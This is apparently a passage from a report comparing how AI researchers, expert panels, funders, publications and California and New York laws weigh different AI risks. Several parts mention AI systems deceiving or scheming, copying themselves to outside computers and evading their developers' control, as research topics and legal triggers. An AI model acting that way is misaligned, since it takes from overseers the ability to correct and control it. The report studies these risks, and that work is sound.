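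Differences in who was surveyed can't fully explain this pattern, because it also appears within the survey by Grace and colleagues. Respondents to that survey gave medians of 5% to 10% for the chance of extinction, yet false information topped their list of concerns, well above an AI with the wrong goals. The two surveys did draw on different groups. UCL emailed anyone who had posted an AI paper, including people who apply AI in other sciences, while Grace and colleagues contacted only researchers who had published at leading venues.

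It is harder to explain why researchers who believe in a 5% risk don't put it first. If the outcome is extinction, a 5% risk to 8 billion people is 400 million expected deaths, and it is difficult to construct an estimate for misinformation or hype that comes close. If researchers ranked their worries by expected deaths, many would name extinction. Since they don't, either they mean something other than expected harm by "worry", or many of them don't fully believe the probabilities they gave.

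Both are probably partly true. People tend to worry about what they can see, and in 2024 researchers could see students handing in chatbot essays and fake videos circulating before elections. Two of the three extinction questions had no deadline, so a respondent could answer 10% while imagining the 23rd century. And someone who comes up with a figure in a few seconds, during a 15-minute questionnaire, doesn't have to revise their other opinions to fit it.

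Respondents may also have thought that a problem can be important without being the best thing to work on now. Grace and colleagues summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI will give you exactly what you ask for, not what you want. About 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally did not think it was more valuable to work on today than the others.

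About 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The question defined safety research as anything aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so some of them may have had risks other than catastrophe in mind. Only half of the 2023 respondents saw bias in AI among the examples, but the results were the same for both groups.

A list reminds people of harms they consider real but would not have thought of first. The UCL team also showed its respondents a list of possible negative impacts, and cybercrime was among the three they ticked most often. When the same people wrote down their greatest worry without a list, only 1.2% of answers mentioned security and 0.9% mentioned fraud, although some answers under "malicious use" may have referred to crime.

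A prioritizer can't infer from either headline figure, the 3% or the 5%, how much weight researchers give existential risk or what share of a budget it deserves. Learning researchers' weights would require asking them about trade-offs, such as how much extra misinformation they would accept in return for cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

### Asking different people

Who is surveyed can change the answer more than how the question is worded. The table compares several groups' median estimates of the risk from AI, except for the summit attendees, who estimated the overall risk to humanity.

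| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts on AI and other catastrophic risks, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 2–5%, depending on the field |
| Authors at leading AI venues, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
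| Audience at a public event at Harvard | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% band |

Grace and colleagues cite the two 2022 results from Karger and colleagues. The Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted its question from the AI Impacts survey. People who attend an event on existential risk are likely to be worried already, and the paper gives this self-selection as a probable reason for the gap. It also notes that AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys and that its question was worded slightly differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a similar skew among people who volunteered to forecast AI benchmarks. Three-quarters of them gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance above 10%, whereas 38% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least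 10%.

The 59 respondents attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, and answered in February 2026. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. The organisers invite people for their work on existential risk, and someone who put the danger at one in a million is unlikely to have chosen that career. The 25% figure is therefore poor evidence about the size of the risk, though it is useful to know what these people believe if they control a budget.

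When asked where the existential-risk community should direct more or fewer resources, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more for preventing a human takeover using AI, in which a small group seizes power and might set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards fewer resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. However, those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for this problem, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer.

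This does not show that the attendees fear a human dictator more than a rogue machine, because the question asked about changes to current spending. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greatest danger could reasonably ask for less spending on it if they think it already receives most of the money. Some respondents may also have assumed that total spending was fixed, and others that it would grow. Before answering, some attendees read memos on the summit's reading list that argued for more attention to human takeover, although the organisers believe that many had formed their views earlier.

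Selection can also lower estimates. The 2026 review of AGI forecasting notes that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field, since pessimists are less likely to enter it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the AI Impacts survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Including them would presumably have raised the reported concern about bias.

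### What has happened since the fieldwork

Both large surveys are old for a field that moves this fast. The UCL answers date from mid-2024. Grace and colleagues collected theirs in October 2023, although the journal version of their paper did not appear until two years later. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its October 2025 FAQ still listed the results as coming soon.

Recent statements suggest that opinion has shifted. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems. In September, the researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and prominent AI pioneers backed his warning (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human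 extinction warning*). However, signatories choose themselves, and the number of signatures doesn't measure how many colleagues read the statement and disagreed.

More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, only 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% preferred faster progress. The questions differ, so the two surveys don't measure a trend precisely, but the gap is large enough to make the earlier percentages an unreliable guide to what researchers think today.

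### Researchers and the public

O'Donovan and colleagues found less difference than they expected between what researchers and the public worry about. They took their list of negative impacts from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Both groups chose disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced contact between people.

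Researchers and the British public disagreed much more about the benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. More than a third of the public, but fewer than 1% of researchers, did not believe that AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. Two groups can therefore rank AI's harms the same way even if they would make very different decisions about whether to build it.

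Bao and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast when they surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with the public. They used latent profile analysis to group people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group of scientists (40.9%, against 21.2% of the public) was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% of scientists were plainly positive, against 4.4% of the public, and 9.5% were sceptical, against 25.3%. People who know the technology well seem to see more benefit in it without dismissing the risk. The Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of the US public with 1,013 AI experts, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, also found the experts more optimistic, though both groups wanted more regulation.

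American polls from 2026 suggest that the public takes extreme outcomes seriously too. In a September poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and worry about losing jobs. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of adults said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, which may account for much of that range. The answers also don't show which harms worry people most, since someone who fears losing their job and someone who fears extinction could both want a slower pace.

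## What happens when experts rate every problem on one scale?

Two studies asked specialists to score a long list on a common scale, which produces a much fuller ranking than asking each researcher to name one greatest worry. Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts judge how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be, and O'Brien and colleagues had 53 specialists judge which of 105 research areas were most worth funding. Both rankings depend heavily on how the researchers built the scale and which experts agreed to use it.

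### Three rounds, 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to famous colleagues, and repeating the questions lets anyone who misread a definition correct their answer. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. They came from 37 countries, though about four-fifths were in Europe or North America. About 45% worked at universities and only 4% at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models.

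The 24 risks range from discrimination and fraud to misalignment. They come from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew well, so 163 people rated AI's lack of transparency but only 34 rated its damage to the environment.

The experts estimated how likely each level of harm from a given risk was "to occur" over the next five years, according to a data page by MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study. They answered by dividing 100 points among five levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). One expert gave discrimination 70 points at level 3 and 30 at level 4, for a mean severity of 3.3.

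The experts all gave ratings for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new precautions specific to AI, and under "pragmatic mitigations" they take cost-effective ones. The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. "Catastrophe" means level 5, which starts at 1 million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to things like rights and democracy.

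| Risk | What it covers | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI that can deceive, design weapons or copy itself | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | Races that lead developers or states to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to cause mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
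| Power centralization | Control and wealth going to those who own powerful AI | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | Errors that AI spreads without anyone intending it | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The five means are within 0.05 points of each other, so we can learn almost nothing from their order. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but their intervals are wide and all overlap.

False information reached the top five for a different reason than dangerous capabilities did. Excluding the points at level 5, false information averages 3.21 and dangerous capabilities 3.08. The panel expected false information to do slightly more damage if no catastrophe happened, and a mean score reflects that. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophe would rank the risks by the last column instead. MIT's *Severity Rankings*, an interactive chart of the results, sorts them that way by default,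 but viewers can switch to mean severity.

### Where discrimination and misalignment came out

Misalignment, the risk closest to loss of control, missed the top five because the experts expected milder harm from it in cases short of catastrophe. They still gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, roughly the same as competitive dynamics and more than false information.

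Averaging gives this kind of risk a low score, as in the invented example earlier. Someone who thinks misaligned AI has a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise expects no noticeable harm, gives it a mean severity of only 1.68. The expert who scored discrimination at 3.3 saw no chance of catastrophe, yet that score is within 0.2 points of the top of the table.

Averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed about misalignment. Some thought it unlikely but possibly sudden and catastrophic, and others thought it implausible with current kinds of AI. A panel average of 17% could mean that most people said about 17%, or that half said 2% and half said 32%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, and list misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization among the disputed cases. Past frequencies give forecasters little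 evidence about such outcomes.

The list splits unfair treatment into two risks. "Discrimination" covers unequal treatment of people because of race, gender and similar characteristics, and "unequal performance" covers systems that work worse for some groups. Neither reached the top five for severity. With pragmatic mitigations, the panel put the chance of catastrophe from each between 5% and 10%. Its estimate for misalignment fell to 9%, which is in the same range.

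The experts gave biased software and rogue AI similar chances of causing a catastrophe within five years, and their comments suggest how biased software could do so. One panellist thought that even with pragmatic mitigations it would be hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below 20 billion dollars a year. Over five years that is 100 billion dollars, the threshold for level 5. Another expert discussed a formula for estimating kidney function that makes some groups of patients look healthier than they are, so that fewer of them get transplants. The expert estimated that this causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. Fewer than 100 deaths would be level 3, and several hundred would be level 4.

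Both cases depend on adding up many small harms, and the question's wording leaves open whether experts should do this. An expert who looked for a single event would have scored discrimination lower. The expert who raised the kidney formula also asked what the formula should be compared with, since the alternative might be an expensive test that the same patients' insurance doesn't cover.

### The severity scale as a table of exchange rates

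To put such different harms on one scale, Saeri and colleagues described each level separately for ten areas of harm, including deaths and injuries, financial loss, differential treatment, democratic norms and privacy. Harms at the same level get the same score, so the descriptions determine how severe a harm in one area must be to count as equal to a harm in another. These are the top three levels for four of the ten areas.

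| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Widespread or institutionalised discrimination | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Systemic oppression, up to apartheid-like conditions | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to society-wide surveillance |
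| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression at global scale | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

Some of these rates are hard to defend. A data breach affecting 2 million people scores the same as 500,000 deaths, and a financial loss of $100 billion scores the same as human extinction. That loss would be less than 0.1% of the world's annual economic output.

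Dividing the financial thresholds by the numbers of deaths gives the implied price of a life. At the bottom of level 4, 100 deaths correspond to $100 million, or $1 million each. At the top of that level, 1 million deaths correspond to $10 billion, or $10,000 each. At the bottom of level 5, the price is $100,000. These prices follow from giving each area of harm its own round numbers, and nobody on the team chose them.

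Because the scale puts a low monetary value on a life, a risk can reach the top level much more easily through financial losses than through deaths. This gives extra weight to risks with large economic costs, such as fraud, compared with risks that mainly kill people.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem. For example, they say permanent authoritarian rule might be rated alongside more than 100 million deaths rather than 1 million. That change would give the worst outcomes of power centralization 100 times the weight they have here. The experts may also have had different kinds of harm in mind when they scored the same risk, and may have found it easier to picture a catastrophic attack than a slow, catastrophic change in society. Saeri and colleagues think that agreeing on a better scale would require a separate Delphi study.

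The first version of the survey set the threshold for catastrophic financial loss at 10 billion dollars. Before the study began, six experts tried out the survey while thinking aloud and found that figure too low. The paper cites estimates that some cybercrime damage already exceeds 10 billion dollars a year, so some experts might have rated a catastrophe as certain. The team raised the threshold to 100 billion dollars, which also multiplied the implied dollar value of a life by ten.

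The change left a gap, because level 4 still ends at 10 billion dollars. A loss of 50 billion dollars fits no level, so each expert had to decide whether to round it up or down. The team chose not to add a sixth level because it would have made the survey more tiring for little gain in precision.

Experts could not have compared discrimination with bioweapons without a common scale, and any such scale has to set exchange rates between kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues published their full scale, so readers can see which rates they reject. But readers can't correct the results, because an expert who put 20 points on "catastrophic" did not record whether those points stood for deaths, money or lost freedom.

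### What "a 10% chance of catastrophe" refers to

The study's panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, lists the result for those 18 risks first among its findings.

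The experts' answers cover financial losses and damage to rights, democracy and privacy as well as deaths, so this result doesn't mean that each of the eighteen risks has a 10% chance of killing a million people. A 10% chance that AI-related fraud costs the world 100 billion dollars over five years, for example, isn't surprising. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as averages of what the panel believes, not as measured frequencies. They chose 10% as a convenient reference point and warn that small changes to the scale could push individual risks above or below it.

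Combining the 18 figures would also be a mistake. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated. They also did not ask the experts for a combined probability.

The categories also overlap. The paper gives the example of AI helping someone make a bioweapon, which plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". If a company had released the model too early because it was racing competitors, and no regulator had checked it, an expert might also count the attack under "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", so one attack could raise four of the 24 scores. The list includes no comparable set of causes for discrimination, except perhaps governance failure.

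If I had to divide a budget, I would trust the environmental harm result least. The panel gave this risk a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe even with mitigations, which is higher than the chance it gave misalignment. Level 5 in the environmental column means devastation across a continent or worse. It is hard to see how data centres could cause that by 2030, so some of the 34 experts who rated this risk may have been thinking of financial losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may also be unusually worried about their own subject. Because different people rated different risks, a gap between two scores can reflect a difference between the raters.

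### Severity compared with top concerns

The study also let all 272 experts choose up to three risks from the full list that concerned them most over the same five years. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1%), and, tied at 21.6%, dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five for severity but not in the top five here.

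Overreliance on AI had the largest gap in rank of the cases Saeri and colleagues discuss, placing 20th for severity and 8th as a top concern. They suggest that people may find some risks outside their own field especially vivid, or that the experts cared about things the severity scale doesn't measure.

The second explanation seems likely for overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and weaker social ties. None of the ten areas of harm covers loneliness or lost skills, so an expert could give overreliance a high score only for some other harm, such as deaths from bad medical advice. But the group of raters changed along with the question, because only 111 experts considered themselves qualified to rate the severity of overreliance. Comparing those 111 experts' top concerns with everyone else's would help separate the two explanations.

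Concern and severity can also differ when an expert gives extra weight to certainty. In the comments, one expert was most concerned about unequal performance, fraud and polluted information because they were "already materialising" and did not depend on speculative breakthroughs. Someone else might see that certainty as a reason to leave the work to existing regulators.

Severity scores also leave out who suffers the harm. The experts rated vulnerability separately and judged AI users and other affected people highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. Adding those ratings to the severity scores would therefore hardly change the order of the risks. The categories are also broad, and one panellist complained that they did not properly separate a bank that uses a biased system from the person it refuses a loan.

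A risk can lack a meaningful score because the scale doesn't cover harm to its victims. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems, in case they can suffer, but all ten areas of harm concern people, property or the environment. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant.

### Fifty-three specialists and 105 research areas

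Saeri and colleagues ranked problems by how dangerous they are. They did not ask which precautions would work or what they would cost, so the ranking doesn't show where money would do the most good. O'Brien and colleagues asked about money directly, but their survey, published in May 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covered only technical research, not laws or other governance measures.

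Respondents rated each research area from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. The importance rating was about reducing the risk of harm above 100 deaths or $10 billion, and the tractability rating was about whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives a "promise" score of up to 25.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
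|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

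The threshold in the importance question also equates deaths with money. It treats 100 deaths as equivalent to 10 billion dollars, or 100 million dollars per death, which is a thousand times the value at the bottom of level 5 in the Delphi study. Both teams wanted to identify severe harm from AI, but they set very different dollar values on a life, and neither discussed its figure in those terms.

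The order at the top is fragile because the first area's perfect score for importance comes from only three people. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, the area would have dropped to third. Funders would be much safer choosing monitoring AI agents, where nine raters largely agreed, or detecting hidden abilities in models, which came sixth with 16 raters. O'Brien and colleagues call their results directional. Their survey was anonymous, so they could not check whether respondents favoured their own fields.

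The budget in the question also affects the ranking. Tightening access to AI models to prevent theft scored 4.75 for importance, the same as testing for deception, but it came 44th because it scored only 2.75 for tractability. Preventing models from copying themselves to outside computers, a direct defence against loss of control, came 58th, also because of low tractability. A government with a billion dollars and ten years could reasonably rank both much higher.

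### Why fairness has no rank

Only 76 of the 105 areas have a rank. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the other 29 because two or fewer people had rated either their importance or their tractability. Those 29 include every area under fairness (six), ethics (five), privacy (five) and accountability (four), 20 in all. The dropped research includes work on detecting and reducing bias and on preventing AI from concentrating power.

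These areas are missing because of who answered. Respondents first chose the categories they knew well and then rated only the areas within them. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 people, mostly people who had written relevant papers, and spread the invitations fairly evenly across categories. The last 45 invitations went to people in categories with few responses. Even so, 84% of the respondents who described their background were specialists in machine learning or computer science. O'Brien and colleagues say this may have underrepresented views on privacy and fairness.

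The survey's introduction may also have put some people off. It described the aim as preventing harms above 100 deaths or 10 billion dollars, so a researcher who studies biased hiring software could reasonably have concluded that the survey was meant for others. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Whatever the cause, a missing rank does not indicate how people rated an area. If only two respondents had rated bias detection, O'Brien and colleagues would have dropped it whether the ratings for importance and tractability were all 5s, which would give a perfect promise score of 25, or all 1s.

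The dropped areas also include testing whether AI can do AI research by itself. Many people who worry about loss of control consider this ability especially dangerous, because it could speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to supervise it. Few readers would infer from its absence that the specialists thought it unimportant, and the same caution should apply to fairness.

The respondents also did not dismiss every question about values. Managing conflicts between values ranked 10th, and designing AI to accommodate several value systems ranked 19th, though only four people rated each.

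In their online summary, O'Brien and colleagues say that experts rated "subsets" of 105 areas and list the most promising ones, but they don't mention that whole categories, including fairness, went unranked. An appendix to the full report lists the dropped areas. A funder who reads only the summary will see weapons tests and agent monitoring at the top and no mention of fairness, and could easily conclude that experts had compared them and put fairness last.

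The mistake could then reinforce itself. If funders gave less money to fairness research because of the list, fewer people would work on it, and the next survey would have even fewer qualified respondents. Listing the 29 areas in the main table as "not rated" would prevent the misunderstanding with very little effort. Recruiting more fairness researchers would supply the missing ratings, but the threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion would still disadvantage harms spread over many people.

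## Where do published research and official rules put the weight?

Filling in a survey takes an expert little effort, while writing a paper takes months and passing a law takes political support that a government could use for something else. Papers and laws may therefore reveal priorities that surveys miss. They are also harder to interpret, because they depend on what researchers can finish and what legislators can agree on, as well as on what each group considers important.

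### Safety papers catch up with ethics papers

Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into ethics, safety, reliability or everything else. A second pass dropped ethics and safety papers that raised these concerns only as a side note.

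The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the growth came after 2023, when there were 160. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total. In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time.

Safety leads by only 69 papers, so moving 35 papers from safety to ethics would reverse the order. When a different language model repeated the second pass on a sample, it disagreed about 15% of the time on which papers to keep, so classification errors could easily decide which field came first. Such errors can't explain a 38-fold increase, though. Safety leads more clearly, by 1,255 papers to 836, if we leave out the three ethics conferences.

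These counts give mixed support to the complaint that safety research crowds out work on present harms. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled and kept their share across all ten conferences combined. But at the machine-learning and language conferences, which publish more than 97% of the papers, the ethics share fell to 4.2%.

### What the safety papers study

Only 11% of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Part of this gap comes from the coding rules, which don't count abstracts that refer only to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk. A paper about stopping chatbots from helping to build weapons could be meant purely to prevent deaths and still be counted as not mentioning harm to people. The rules don't explain the whole gap, because 37% of the safety abstracts describe no harm of any kind.

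Catastrophic risk is even rarer as a main topic. Of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years, Silva and Oduro place only 28 (1.3%) in the four areas closest to it:

- 14 study scheming and deception by AI systems.
- 11 test for dangerous capabilities.
- 2 study control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is working against its developers.
- 1 studies biological risk.

Almost three-quarters of the safety papers are about interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers internally), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended.

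The figure of 28 is probably an underestimate of the effort against catastrophe. Silva and Oduro counted each paper under one main area, though many people who work on interpretability hope it will eventually reveal a model that is deceiving its developers. They also left out workshops, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which are a natural place to publish a test for dangerous capabilities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their 2025 collection of safety papers because so much new safety work appears outside peer review.

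Still, most safety researchers at these conferences do technical work on current language models rather than study extinction scenarios. In 2020, more than half of the safety papers were about understanding models. By 2025, about 60% were about attacking, defending, testing or restricting them. The most theoretical area, the mathematics of goal-directed agents, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, although the number of papers rose from about six a year to about eight.

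A likely reason is that attacks and defences are easy to score. About 94% of safety papers use automated metrics, and only about 1% study people. A researcher who needs a result before a conference deadline will prefer a problem with a benchmark, whatever they think is most important. Paper counts therefore reflect how easy a problem is to study as well as how important researchers think it is, and we can't separate the two without asking them.

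The division into two fields can also hide harms that safety work itself causes. Several papers in the collection found that toxicity filters and alignment training disadvantage speakers of African American English. All of them were framed as ethics papers, so a reader who followed only the safety literature could miss a side effect of its own methods. (Silva and Oduro build a moral argument on such cases.)

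### How the definition of "safety" changes the count

Silva and Oduro define safety research narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They chose this definition because companies use roughly the same one in their own safety rules. It affects how borderline work is classified. For example, a method for training a model without exposing private data counts as ethics, but an attack that extracts private data from a language model counts as safety.

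Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition of safety that includes robustness, meaning reliable performance on unusual or corrupted inputs. For papers in both collections, Silva and Oduro agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. They classified most of the other "safety" papers as reliability research or general machine learning.

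| Study | Safety papers | Ethics papers | Safety papers per 100 ethics papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro, narrow definition | 2,182 | 4,226 | 52 |
| Roytburg and Miller, broad definition | 2,874 | 2,959 | 97 |

The two studies cover overlapping conferences and the same six years, although Roytburg and Miller did not have the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences. Safety research looks half as big as ethics research in one study and almost equal to it in the other.

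Under an even broader definition of AI safety, very little of the research concerns catastrophic risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 AI papers, mostly peer-reviewed and dating up to November 2023, selected from a search for variants of "safe", "robust" or "align". The most common of its eight types of risk was noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails on blurred images. The rarest was "undesirable behavior", which includes research on whether an AI system would accept correction or rewrite its own code.

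Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the field should define safety broadly. They worry that equating it with existential risk drives away researchers with other motives and leads people who doubt the extinction argument to resist safety measures in general. Both worries are reasonable, but the count supports them only weakly. The review used "robust" as a search term, which favored robustness research, and it left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk happens.

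A funder who hears that safety research is neglected or booming should therefore ask which papers the speaker has counted. This matters most for anyone who ranks problems by neglectedness. Safety has thousands of papers under the broad definition, but research on controlling a deceptive model has about 16 under the narrow one, counting papers on control and scheming together.

### Who works with whom

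Roytburg and Miller also studied who writes papers together. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection, they found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Random pairing would have produced about 50%, since the two groups of specialists are similar in size.

The 83.1% may overstate the divide. The separate figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%) fit the overall figure exactly if the network contains only those two groups. But Roytburg and Miller label 51% of the authors in the network as mixed, because their papers use keywords from both fields. They seem to have either left these authors out of the calculation or assigned each one to a side. Leaving them out would make the divide look sharper than it is, because they are the most likely to work across it.

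Roytburg and Miller have weaker evidence for their claim that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the field labels at random. Almost any two groups of scientists would depend on a few prolific co-authors. Better evidence for a divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five co-author links of each other, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels, though this difference is moderate.

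Few papers try to connect AI safety and AI ethics. In their 2026 study of 3,555 papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 59 that engage with the other field's positions and build something that serves both, which they call critical bridging. Another 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without working through the disagreements. Safety papers were somewhat more likely to bridge (2.1% against 1.2%), and ethics papers were more than four times as likely to reject the other field's framing outright.

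The bridging papers often address whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of them cover moral reasoning and 25% cover reward modelling, a safety technique for training a model on human preferences. Each topic appears in only about 10% of the papers that don't engage with the other field. None of the 59 bridging papers covers robustness, such as protecting a model against corrupted images. This makes sense, because developers have to decide whose preferences to use when they train a model on them, but robustness work like this doesn't require that choice.

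The study's ethics papers all come from two specialist conferences. Silva and Oduro found that about two-thirds of ethics papers appear at general machine-learning and language conferences, where their authors work alongside safety researchers. Bridging may therefore be more common than 59 papers suggest.

### A threshold of 50 people

Laws set priorities more firmly than research habits do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. All of these developers must report serious incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

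The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
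- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act was at first stricter than California's law in most respects, but lawmakers then amended it to be more like California's. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

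| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
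| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Because New York copied the definition, the match is poor evidence that the two legislatures independently arrived at the same weights.

An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A later analysis by the same committee puts it at more than 50. Dividing the bill's $1 billion damage threshold by 50 gives $20 million per death or serious injury, a fifth of the rate implied by the threshold in O'Brien and colleagues' survey.

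Applying the definition to the cases at the start of this report shows that the number matters less than the other conditions.

| Case | Would it meet the definition? |
|---|---|
| Health algorithm that refers too few Black patients | No. The harm builds up over many decisions, and the algorithm does none of the three listed things. |
| Phishing emails in the name of a welfare agency | Almost certainly not. People ran the campaign, and nothing suggests a billion dollars in damage. |
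| Breach of the Medicare portal | No. The agent's conduct arguably fits, but nobody died and the damage was small. |
| Toxic agent that kills 500 people | Yes, if a covered model gave expert-level help. |
| Paperclip maximizer | Yes, and it meets the same threshold as an incident that kills 51 people. |

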